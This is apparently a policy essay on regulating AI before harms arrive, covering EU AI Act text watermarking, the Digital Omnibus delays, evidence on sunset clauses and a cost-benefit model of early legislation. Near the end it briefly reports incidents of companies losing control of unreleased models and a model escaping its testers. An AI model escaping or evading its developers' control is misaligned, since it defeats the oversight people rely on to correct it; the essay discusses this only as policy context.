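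Many Claude users objected, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that they feared readers would assume AI had done all the work when it had only helped. They had some reason to worry, since Uuk cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Article 50 exempts standard editing such as grammar correction, which Anthropic marks anyway. Yet a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it.

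Anthropic's explanation largely answers the complaint about grammar. The mark exists only in words that Claude chose, so a text with a few corrected commas contains almost nothing to detect. In a translation, though, Claude chooses every word. If an engineer writes a report in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the same mark as a report Claude wrote from scratch. This could affect many people, since CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* cites an estimate that speakers of English as an additional language outnumber native speakers by about four to one.

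Mike Masnick blames the law itself in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He argues that the EU wrote it to counter a wave of deceptive deepfakes that never came, and that it has instead given people who dislike all AI use a way to accuse others of using AI. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marks by region, but Masnick doubts this because websites often restrict features by country.

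Masnick is right that the predicted wave of deceptive election deepfakes has not appeared, but sexual deepfakes have harmed a great many people. Marking these deepfakes as AI-generated does little for the victims, because a woman whose colleagues share a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

Supporters of the duty have answered some of these objections. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, argues in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that companies may still mark edited text, even though the exemption for editing means they don't have to. She thinks Article 50 exists to alert readers that AI may have generated or altered a text, without telling them who wrote it, much as a car's registered keeper may not have been the driver. If readers draw the wrong conclusion from a mark, she regards that as a matter of social norms. Her reading of the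 law is fair, but it does little to help the engineer, whose readers may not know how to interpret the mark.

The code's drafters and the Commission replied mainly to a different complaint, that watermarks make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the threshold, discussed with the main companies, was 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Uuk reports that a Commission spokesperson also rejected the complaint. Evidence from Google supports them on this point. In a test on almost 20 million Gemini responses, users rated the watermarked answers as highly as the unmarked ones.

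The people legislators feared most may still avoid the marks. Within a day of Anthropic's announcement, thousands of developers had bookmarked a free tool for removing them, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can also switch its watermark off. Edwards thinks marks will remain useful in ordinary commerce because she expects most people not to bother with removal tools. But she doubts the value of labelling duties in general, because only honest people comply with them, and she compares them with the failed attempts to make senders label spam.

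Few people can check for a text mark. As of early December, Anthropic's text detector was open only to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, and to some business customers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose 2022 proposal is an ancestor of the current method, welcomed the law but was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Opening the detectors to everyone would let a voter check a suspicious text, which was much of the point of the rule, but it would also let a hostile reader check the engineer's report.

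The wording of Article 50 should age better than the threshold for systemic risk. It requires marks on AI-generated content to be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", considering cost and the state of the art. Edwards concludes that the existence of a tool for removing marks does not put a company in breach if the company has taken good current precautions. As methods improve, the same wording will require more of companies.

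### What the Commission can change by itself

Schrepel studied how easily EU legislators and officials can update the eight Acts on the digital economy that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024. He assessed each Act against 14 criteria in four groups, which cover whether officials must watch a law's effects, what prompts a change, how the change can happen, and who learns from experience and proposes revisions. He found that some parts of the AI Act are flexible and others are rigid.

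| Part of the AI Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| The 10²⁵ threshold and other criteria for systemic risk | Delegated act |
| The list of high-risk uses | Delegated act |
| Technical documentation and some assessment procedures | Delegated act |
| The definition of an AI system | Full legislation |
| The banned practices | Full legislation |
| The duty to mark AI content | Full legislation, though the Commission can issue guidance and approve codes |
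| The dates on which duties begin | Full legislation |

Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) reports that about 75% of the eight Acts require officials to collect data on the law's effects. Only the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Two of the eight Acts require machine-readable reports. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate", which let the Commission avoid a review. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision.

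The AI Act requires more reviews than most laws. The Commission must assess the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses every year, and broader matters every four years. Schrepel considers even a year too slow for AI. He also objects that the Commission is allowed, but not required, to propose changes when technology shifts. He would keep basic principles in legislation and let officials update technical thresholds, as the Act already allows for the 10²⁵ figure for training compute. He accepts that people cannot plan around rules that officials may alter at will.

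The study counts written provisions, so it cannot show which laws officials will actually update. The criticism that only the Commission can start revisions is weaker than it sounds, because the EU treaties give the Commission an almost exclusive right to propose legislation of any kind. Schrepel's essay also assumes that full legislation takes years, but the first substantial amendment of the AI Act was much quicker.

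### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that amends several laws at once, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and the governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to CMS (2026). The law came into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the Commission proposed it.

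| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking by new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and took AI in machinery out of the high-risk rules. It did not change the substance of the list of high-risk uses, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Negotiators added the ban on nudification tools, which the Commission had not proposed.

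Supporters can present the amendment as a timely correction. Parliament said in an announcement, reposted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, that the delay would prevent legal uncertainty and leave time to finish the standards, the technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's general requirements. Without them, a small company selling software to rank job applicants would have had to guess how much testing was enough. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. The Act's main structure survived, and the same bill let legislators respond to a harm that had become much more visible since the Commission proposed it.

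The delay can also be read as proof that the EU legislated too hastily. Masnick says it "rushed out" the Act because it believed it had regulated social media too late. Legislators set binding dates before anyone had written the standards the duties depended on, and the delay came into force less than a week before the first of those dates. Companies that had prepared on time spent money early, while those that had waited gained 16 months, so companies may wait next time. A job applicant rejected by a badly tested system in autumn 2026 also lacks the protection that the original timetable promised.

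More than three years passed between the Commission's draft and the Act's entry into force, so the haste was mostly in the timetable for its duties. Those duties were delayed because of a wrong forecast about how quickly committees would write standards, not about AI. Lawmakers could easily have planned for that mistake. The Commission's 2025 proposal tied the start of the duties to its own confirmation that standards and guidance were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible. The UK Parliament did something similar in 2000, when it made its register of encryption providers depend on a minister's order. The European Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty but again assume that the standards will be ready in time.

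The delay also postpones any test of the 2021 forecast about which uses of AI are dangerous. Regulators cannot learn whether the high-risk list covers the right systems, or whether the duties protect anyone, until companies have to comply. For most of the listed uses, that will be more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the list.

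## What studies of sunset clauses have found

Updating the EU's AI Act in 2026 required enough legislators to agree to amend it. A sunset clause does not depend on such an agreement, because the law ends if legislators do nothing. Legislatures have let many temporary laws lapse, so sunset clauses do remove some old rules. There is much less evidence that the deadline makes legislators study a law's effects. Most of the research concerns agencies, tax breaks and ordinary regulations rather than technology.

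### The case for deciding twice

Gersen (2007) argued in *Temporary Legislation* that Congress should usually respond to a newly recognised risk with a temporary law. A legislature that acts on a new danger knows little about it and may well choose the wrong rule. If the law expires after a few years, the legislature has to decide again, and by then it should know more.

Gersen expected two other benefits from temporary laws. People tend to overestimate new or vivid dangers, such as plane crashes, and press politicians to act at once. A temporary law lets politicians act while fear is high and puts off any lasting commitment until the fear has faded. The second benefit is better information from lobbyists. Companies often know more about their business than legislators do, and a lobbyist who will need a renewal in three years has a reason not to mislead legislators now.

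A second vote takes up legislators' time, but Gersen doubted that temporary laws take more time and effort overall, since opponents have little reason to campaign for the repeal of a law that will soon end. Gersen was more worried that legislators would ignore information gained since the first vote, or take less care over a law because it was temporary. Companies may also behave differently under a law they expect to end, which makes the trial period a poor guide to how a permanent law would work. If passing the law was the right decision, the second vote mainly gives opponents another chance to defeat it.

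A ban on something that hasn't happened yet is also difficult to review. If a city fears accidents and bans delivery robots from its pavements for three years, it will have no accident figures of its own when the ban comes up for renewal. It can learn only from cities that allowed the robots.

### The terrorism laws after 2001

Gersen tested the theory on laws Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks, the companies that insure insurers said they would stop covering terrorism, and the industry predicted a crisis when old policies expired on 1 January 2002. Congress took until November 2002 to pass the act, which made the federal government share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years.

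The market for terrorism insurance had partly recovered by April 2002, when more than a dozen firms were selling cover at much lower prices than earlier that year. The time limit looked sensible because Congress had not committed to a permanent scheme that might be unnecessary. In 2005 Congress considered several bills and chose a moderate one, which renewed the scheme with another end date but required larger losses before the government would pay.

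The prediction about lobbyists was less accurate. Private insurers had needed government help with floods and earthquakes for decades, and some had lobbied for a similar federal scheme to cover natural disasters. Yet industry representatives told Congress that terrorism was a unique risk, unlike natural disasters, which private companies could insure. Gersen called this "something of an embarrassment" for part of the theory and judged the overall results mixed. Congress renewed the scheme again in 2007, 2015 and 2019, so it has far outlasted the temporary insurance shortage it was meant to address.

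The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law six weeks after the September 11 attacks. About half of its powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, Congress made most of these permanent in March 2006 and set new end dates for the most disputed ones.

Those remaining powers expired in June 2015, but Congress restored them within days through the USA FREEDOM Act, as Underhill and Ayres (2022) mention in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*. The new act also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. This is close to what Gersen hoped for, since Congress changed the law after learning more about its effects. But the information came from Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked secret documents in 2013, rather than from an official review. The deadline gave critics a date by which Congress had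 to respond. The powers lapsed again in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

Congress's treatment of other temporary laws has varied. It let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years, despite proposals to keep it. It made a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers permanent despite extensive evidence that the credit hardly affected hiring, but it ended a tax break for legal services paid for by employers. Gersen concluded from such cases that Congress neither renews temporary laws automatically nor always lets them expire. The cases also show that good evidence does not necessarily decide whether Congress renews a law.

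### Israel's temporary laws

Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* reports that in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, temporary laws made up 3.49% of those passed by the first Knesset, elected in 1949, and 15.41% of those passed by the 19th, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, although scholars often assume that legislatures renew such laws indefinitely.

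Bar-Siman-Tov nevertheless concluded that the results challenged the link between temporary laws and better regulation. A companion study, *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019), suggests one reason. It found that Israeli legislators had many practical reasons for limiting a law's life, but that governments also used end dates to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny by parliament, the press and the courts. Government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. A government that adds an end date to quieten opponents may have no plan to study the law's effects.

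The high expiry rate does not show that legislators were learning either. A law that funds emergency shelters for one winter expires as planned, whether or not anyone checks how well the shelters worked. The Israeli figures are therefore better evidence that sunset clauses prevent lock-in than that the clauses correct mistaken forecasts.

### Reviews in Germany, South Korea and elsewhere

Veit and Jantz (2011), in *Sunset Legislation als Instrument der besseren Rechtsetzung*, compared experience with sunset and review clauses in the United States, Australia, Switzerland and Germany. Freytag and Schuhmann (2022), in *Bürokratieabbau durch Sunset-Legislation*, drew on several works by the same pair and found mixed results in a larger group of countries. Reviews usually led to a rule's renewal, with or without changes, and seldom ended it. The offices responsible for the reviews often lacked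 time or money and made little use of scientific expertise. But the reviews strengthened parliaments' control over the civil service and produced better data on what rules had done.

South Korea's ministries must review their laws and regulations every three to five years, and some authorities have had to review an average of one regulation a day. At that pace, they are unlikely to study any regulation thoroughly.

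Some German states have gone much further than the federal government. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous, began putting time limits on nearly all its laws in 2005. Freytag and Schuhmann list it among at least five states with a general duty to put time limits on new administrative rules and review them later, but they give no figures for how many rules ended as a result. Officials drafting a federal bill must consider whether it could be temporary. This requirement has made little difference, and Germany's federal audit office criticised officials in 2010 for not following it properly.

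The most favourable comparison comes from Hoffmann and Kullas (2026), in *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit*, published by a foundation that represents family businesses. They concluded that Idaho, Virginia, South Korea and Australia had all clearly reduced the burden of regulation. The four succeeded mainly with regulations written by officials. Hoffmann and Kullas think this approach is much harder to apply to statutes, because evaluating them and acting on the results involves more politics and procedure.

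It is also unclear how much of the reduction the sunset clauses caused. All four governments took other steps at the same time, such as setting numerical targets for cutting rules or publicising which authorities had fallen behind. Hoffmann and Kullas say that cutting bureaucracy works best when it is the government's top priority. A government with that priority might have cut many of the same rules without expiry dates.

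### Sunset commissions in the American states

American states have the longest experience with regular sunset reviews. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. These laws mostly put end dates on public agencies and licensing boards rather than on individual statutes. By 1990, 12 states had stopped their reviews, according to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite. The reasons included cost, heavy lobbying, little public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

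Texas still has one of the best-known sunset review systems. A commission holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish each agency, and the agency closes automatically if legislators do nothing. *There Goes the Sun* (2026), from the Knee Regulatory Research Center, reports that the commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025 and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations.

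Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states.

| State | Years | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Alaska | 2012–2014 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| All 11 states | | 505 | 104 | 21% |

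Outside Ohio, about 11% of reviews ended a board or law. Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Even when a review ends a board or law, little may change. After a 2002 review, Maryland closed its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with an electric current, because the board had too few licence holders to pay for itself. A committee of the State Board of Nursing took over the same work.

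These counts leave out changes that fall short of closure. In a small sample of reports, Baugus and Bose found that more boards and laws survived with significant changes than without them. A review can do good by making a board drop a pointless exam, and such reforms may be the main benefit of sunset reviews.

Estimates of the money saved by sunset reviews vary widely. A study for Nevada's legislature put Texas's savings at $783.7 million over 27 years, against $28.6 million spent on reviews. That is about $27 for each dollar, but the savings figure comes from official estimates of what proposed bills would cost, which may not match what happened. The economist Jonathan Waller compared government spending per head in states with and without sunset laws and found no statistically significant difference. Baugus and Bose point out that both results could be right if the states that adopted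 the reviews had been wasteful and then became about as efficient as the others.

### Did sunset laws make states much richer?

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones 2026), which appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, reports a far larger effect. It uses about 60 years of data, beginning in 1963, to estimate how sunset laws affected each state's economic output per person. One estimate is a rise of 59.8%, or $14,000 a person in 2022 dollars. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives a lower figure of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption, with the gains tapering off after about five years.

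Both figures come from a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose output per head rose over ten years from $30,000 to $36,000 in a state that adopted a sunset law, and from $28,000 to $32,000 in similar states that didn't. The adopting state gained $6,000 and the others $4,000, so the method attributes the extra $2,000 to the law. This is correct only if the adopting state would also have gained $4,000 without the law. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and it can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same state without the law.

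Even the lower estimate is hard to believe. A 27% gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Output per head in the United States has typically grown by around 2% a year, so agency reviews would have had to more than double a state's growth rate for a decade. Quandt and Jones think the gain came from an initial clear-out of low-value agencies and rules. But the reviews that Baugus and Bose counted often concerned small boards, and most ended in renewal.

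The comparison is also weak because most states adopted sunset laws at about the same time. If 36 had done so by 1982, only 14 were left for comparison in the following years. The adopters also included oil producers such as Texas and Alaska, which boomed when oil prices rose in the late 1970s. Unless the researchers adjusted fully for this, the estimated effect of sunset laws would include some of the boom. When the researchers left out states without a good match as a check, the average effect became meaningfully smaller, and for some groups of adopters the estimate was negative.

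The other method, synthetic control, gives a more believable result. Researchers combine data from other states, for example half Kentucky, a third Georgia and a sixth Indiana, in proportions that closely match a state's economy before its law. The gap that later opens between the state and this combination is the estimated effect of the law. Quandt and Jones found a robust effect only for Tennessee, where output per person rose about $3,000 above the combination's after 1991, when the state adopted its law on regulations.

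Tennessee's law is unusually strict because new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The state also reviews its agencies. Synthetic control cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that happened only in Tennessee, such as the opening of General Motors' Saturn car factory there in 1990. Only four states had put end dates on their rules. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to judge. Tennessee was the only clear success among the four, which is a reason to study its system but does not prove that other states would gain by copying it.

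Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws and called the study the most rigorous test so far. This affiliation does not make the results wrong, and other economists can check them because the data are public.

Even a reliable estimate of how sunset clauses affect a state's output would not show whether they repair outdated laws. A state can raise its output by scrapping a useful safety rule, while rewriting an old privacy law to cover new technology may leave output unchanged. Research on the number of rules has the same problem, because having fewer rules doesn't mean that the remaining ones fit current harms. For example, the campaign group Idaho Freedom Foundation quotes a study by the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove, who found that states with sunset provisions tended to have less regulation.

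### Easier to pass

An end date can help pass a bill that might otherwise fail. Underhill and Ayres report that Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied a random sample of 1,025 bills introduced in Congress between 2007 and 2009. About 31% had some kind of time limit. Of these, 13% became law, compared with 5% of permanent bills. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill without another time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. The gap between 13% and 5% probably overstates the effect of a time limit, because some bills that Congress has to pass regularly, such as those that keep programmes running, have end dates anyway.

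Underhill and Ayres tested whether people like a law better when it has an end date. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults online and gave each a description of one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law was conservative, liberal or neutral, and whether it had no end date, a five-year limit, or a five-year limit that applied unless the health department certified that the law had worked.

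End dates did not raise support overall. They raised it only for conservative laws, because liberals became more willing to accept those laws but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and warn that it could gradually shift legislation in a conservative direction. However, the participants were not legislators, and the sample was too small to give firm results for liberals and conservatives separately. The pattern may also be specific to American politics in 2019.

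In a result more relevant to early laws, people were more likely to think a law would work when they read that it had an ordinary five-year limit, although its contents were the same. An end date may therefore make a weak law look better. The limit also made people think Congress was less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective, but the tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers does not support that belief.

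Sunset clauses can also hide costs. In 2017 Congress set many of its tax cuts to expire after 2025, which held the act's official ten-year cost to $1.5 trillion instead of about $2.2 trillion. Critics predicted that Congress would extend the cuts before they expired, and in July 2025 it made most of them permanent.

### Lobbying, uncertainty and lasting effects

Each renewal gives interest groups another chance to rewrite the law. Freytag and Schuhmann expect the people who benefit from a rule to be better organised than those who would gain from its end. Underhill and Ayres cite the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, who argues that legislators can demand concessions from groups that fear losing a favoured policy. Gersen hoped that repeated dealings with legislators would keep lobbyists honest, but those dealings can also make legislators dependent on lobbyists.

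An approaching end date makes planning harder for people who must obey a law or rely on it. Underhill and Ayres give the example of tax credits for renewable energy, whose expiry dates may discourage investments that take many years to pay off. A company required to build new equipment might likewise wait to see whether Congress renews the requirement. If enough companies wait, the law will have had little effect when legislators judge it.

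Fagan's *After the sunset* explores how a temporary law can also go on affecting behaviour after it ends. Some people obey a law only because they fear punishment and stop when it expires, but others keep complying without any enforcement. Suppose a state makes cafés list allergens on their menus for five years. When the requirement ends, many cafés will probably keep printing the list, because they already have the information and customers expect to see it.

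Letting a law expire does not undo everything it did. This can be an advantage if the law was sound, because a short period of enforcement may produce a lasting habit. But if the forecast behind the law was wrong, a rule that made shops install a useless security system might leave them paying for it for years after the legislature admitted the mistake.

### Sunset clauses and review clauses

Freytag and Schuhmann, citing the OECD, report that many of its mostly wealthy member countries require reviews of existing rules, while fewer than half use clauses that end them. Hoffmann and Kullas call a review clause a "soft" sunset and argue that a "hard" one, which ends the rule, puts more pressure on officials to carry out the review and act on it.

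Germany's experience supports their view. Since 2013 the government has had to evaluate every significant federal law and regulation within three to five years after it takes effect, but ministries have not done this consistently, and critics have complained about the quality of the reports. A bad or missing report has no automatic consequence for the law. Rules with end dates do not always get good evaluations either, as South Korea's workload shows.

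The choice depends partly on which failure would do more harm.

| Provision | If the legislature does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The law continues | Nobody acts on the report |
| Sunset clause | The law ends | A useful law lapses in a political deadlock |
| Sunset unless an evaluator finds that the law works | The evaluation can decide | The evaluator comes under pressure to approve |

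Underhill and Ayres describe two ways to make a law's continuation depend on an evaluation. In one, the law continues automatically if the evaluation is favourable. In the other, a favourable evaluation only allows the legislature to renew the law, so a deadlock can still end a law that works. They suggest that opponents of a law might accept such an arrangement as a kind of experiment, since each side expects the evidence to support its view. In their own study, however, the arrangement won no more support than an ordinary end date.

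Evaluators also need something to count, which is a particular problem for laws against predicted harms. If a law against cloned voices in telephone fraud produces no prosecutions in five years, it may have deterred fraudsters, the fraud may never have become common, or the police may not have enforced the law. An evaluator can't tell which of these happened from the number of prosecutions alone. Someone would have to record cases of the fraud from the start, including cases the law failed to cover. The 1994 assault weapons ban came closer to this than most laws, because Congress told the Attorney General to study its effect on violent and drug-related crime before it expired.

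### What has not been tested

Freytag and Schuhmann argue that sunset clauses suit markets where technology changes quickly, because regular reviews can keep the rules up to date. Their argument is reasonable, but they do not test it. The studies by Fagan and Bilgel and by Bar-Siman-Tov mix many kinds of law, and the American state reviews mostly concern agencies. No well-known study compares technology laws that had end dates with similar ones that did not.

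The existing results may not apply to technology laws. Reviewers can examine a licensing board's staff, budgets and complaint records, while a law against a new kind of image may leave almost no records, as happened with California's election deepfake law, AB 730. But a technology law may also have fewer defenders than an agency, whose employees want to keep their jobs. Legislators might therefore find it easier to end such a law, as Utah did when it repealed its digital signature act, though that took 11 years and a new bill.

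A useful study could compare American states that have passed similar deepfake laws, some with end dates and some without. It would record whether each amendment extended the law to a new form of the harm or only changed the date. It would also have to account for how legislators choose which laws get end dates, since they may add them mainly to the laws they trust least. Those laws would probably do worse even if the end dates helped.

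## When to legislate before the harm has arrived

A sunset clause limits how long a mistaken law lasts, but a legislature must first decide whether to pass the law. It must either act on a guess or act late, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Economists who study lawmaking compare this choice to a company deciding when to invest. A small model of the choice helps explain why people disagree about the AI bills now before Congress.

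### A choice in two periods

Suppose officials expect criminals to clone bank customers' voices and order transfers by phone. The legislature could require banks to ring customers back before carrying out any large phone order. For the next three years nobody knows whether the forecast is right, but after that everybody does. A legislature that waited can then pass the rule if the fraud has become common, and one that acted early can repeal it if it was a mistake.

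| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the forecast is right, so that the fraud becomes common in the form the rule covers | 30% |
| H | Harm avoided by acting early, which is the thefts the rule prevents in the first period minus the cost of the calls | $100 million |
| M | Cost of a misdirected rule, which is what banks and customers spend on useless calls in the first period | $30 million |
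| R | Cost of repealing the rule later, including the cost to banks of dismantling their systems | $20 million |

Acting early gains H if the forecast is right and loses M and R if it is wrong. It is therefore better than waiting, on average, when

p × H > (1 − p) × (M + R)

In the example, the expected gain is 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, and the expected loss is 0.7 × $50 million, or $35 million, so waiting is better by $5 million. The expected gain and loss are equal when p is (M + R) ÷ (H + M + R), which here is 50 ÷ 150, or one third.

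Legislators can easily overestimate p, the chance that the harm arrives in the form the rule covers. Suppose experts put the chance of widespread voice-cloning fraud at 60%, and a rule covers calls to banks. If there is only an even chance that the criminals will ring banks instead of, say, the victims' relatives, p is 30%. A legislature that used 60% would expect a gain of $60 million and a loss of $20 million, and would pass the rule. At 30%, the expected gain is $30 million and the expected loss is $35 million, so the rule isn't worth passing.

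### What tips the answer

Each row of the next table changes one figure and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $35m | Wait | 33% |
| p rises to 40% | $40m | $30m | Act | 33% |
| Lasting harm raises H to $200m | $60m | $35m | Act | 20% |
| Slow repeal raises R to $110m | $30m | $98m | Wait | 58% |
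| A credible sunset clause cuts R to $5m | $30m | $24.5m | Act | 26% |

Irreversible harm favours early action because a later law can't undo it. If many victims lose their homes as well as their savings, H doubles, because a rule passed three years later won't return their homes. If banks could recover most of the stolen money, H might be only $40 million, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

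The fourth row shows the effect of lock-in. The companies that sell call-back systems defend the rule, so the legislature takes another nine years to repeal it. At $30 million every three years, that adds $90 million to the original $20 million.

With a sunset clause, the remaining cost is that banks have to switch off their systems. The clause lowers the cost of error only if people believe that the legislature will let a useless rule lapse, and legislatures have a mixed record of doing so. If banks delay installing proper systems because they expect the rule to end, and H falls to $80 million as a result, the expected gain is $24 million and acting early is no longer worthwhile.

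### Learning while waiting

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares adopting a law to buying a productive asset. A legislature pays now for benefits it expects later, and it can't get the money back if the rule proves useless. Since the legislature can usually postpone the decision, waiting has value. *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* (Fagan and Khan) lists the conditions under which the 2004 published version of that model favours delay. The costs of lawmaking must be unrecoverable, the future must become clearer with time, the rule must gain value over time, and its immediate benefits must be small.

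The second condition is easy to take for granted. In the bank example, everybody knows the truth after three years, but a legislature that waits without collecting information may learn nothing. California's legislative staff were in roughly that position when they reviewed the state's 2019 election deepfake law.

Parisi and colleagues allowed for this by extending their model to laws that give the legislature new information once they are in force. A rule that only required banks to report suspected voice clones would not directly prevent any theft, but it would cost little and would show where the criminals were calling. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, was based on the same reasoning. Its stated purpose was to test advanced AI so that Congress would have "empirical data, lessons, and insights" before making lasting rules.

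Parisi and colleagues also considered legislators' impatience. A politician facing an election next year may pass a law too early because voters will reward the announcement, while the consequences of a mistake will fall on somebody else later. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, point out more generally that a law's timing affects which groups gain and which lose. They argue that rules about timing can make legislators serve the public better. For example, if a bill on AI companies takes effect several years after the vote, a senator can't be sure which company will be leading by then, which makes it harder to write the bill to favour one of them.

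Fagan and Khan model how people prepare for a coming law. The legislature announces a date, and citizens then decide how much to invest in making the law work, for instance by staying in an area that a new sea wall will protect. The further off the date, the less they invest, so the legislature should act earlier than it would if it ignored their response. But if it builds the wall too early, it may put it in the wrong place. The model assumes that legislators and citizens want the same thing, which is truer of people threatened by floods than of companies facing a costly rule.

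### The case for waiting

The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they will cause serious harm. Courts and regulators would deal with the harms that do appear, mostly under existing law. One point in his favour is that some of the losses early rules cause are invisible. If a rule stops a company from building a tool that would have read letters aloud to blind people, nobody campaigns for the missing tool, so legislators underestimate the loss. Existing law can also cover harms that its drafters did not foresee. For example, the 1991 statute on automated calls turned out to apply to a cloned voice of President Biden.

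In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI regulation. The name is partly misleading, because a moratorium that binds every state removes the chance to learn by comparing states that regulate with states that do not.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who examined the election deepfakes of 2024, compare AI to electricity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Electricity took decades to change factories because companies had to reorganise their work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, society will have time to see harms and respond, so H is smaller than alarmed forecasts suggest. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a shock whatever form it takes. For example, hospitals with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI model carried it out. Most of the anticipatory laws of the past 30 years got the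 form of the harm wrong, and resilience protects against that mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should make it a priority to reduce uncertainty, and they favour measures such as monitoring AI failures. They have also argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, a formula that needs p, the probability of harm, can't be used for the risks that matter most.

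### The case for acting now

Supporters of early laws think that AI could do damage that no later law would repair. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026) in which a coalition of organisations wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and that the companies' voluntary openness would fall short without binding federal standards. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves, and that it should not repeat the mistake.

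Both relied on recent events as well as forecasts. The ARI letter cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" that summer and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), opinion in Washington had already begun to shift in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks.

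These incidents are the best answer to "AI as Normal Technology". Slow adoption protects a hospital that has yet to buy an AI system, but it doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes from the company testing it. The incidents don't prove that a catastrophe is coming, and those who prefer to wait can say that smaller accidents gave the kind of warning they had expected. But Congress has not yet passed a law in response.

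The calculation for severe risks is very different from the bank example. Suppose a law would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the forecast is right and would cost $5 billion, including repeal, if it is wrong. The law breaks even if the forecast has about a 0.5% chance of being right. At a 1% chance, the expected gain is $10 billion and the expected loss is just under $5 billion, so the legislature should act. At 0.1%, the expected gain is $1 billion and the expected loss is still about $5 billion, so it should wait. Those two chances differ by a factor of ten, and published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by much more.

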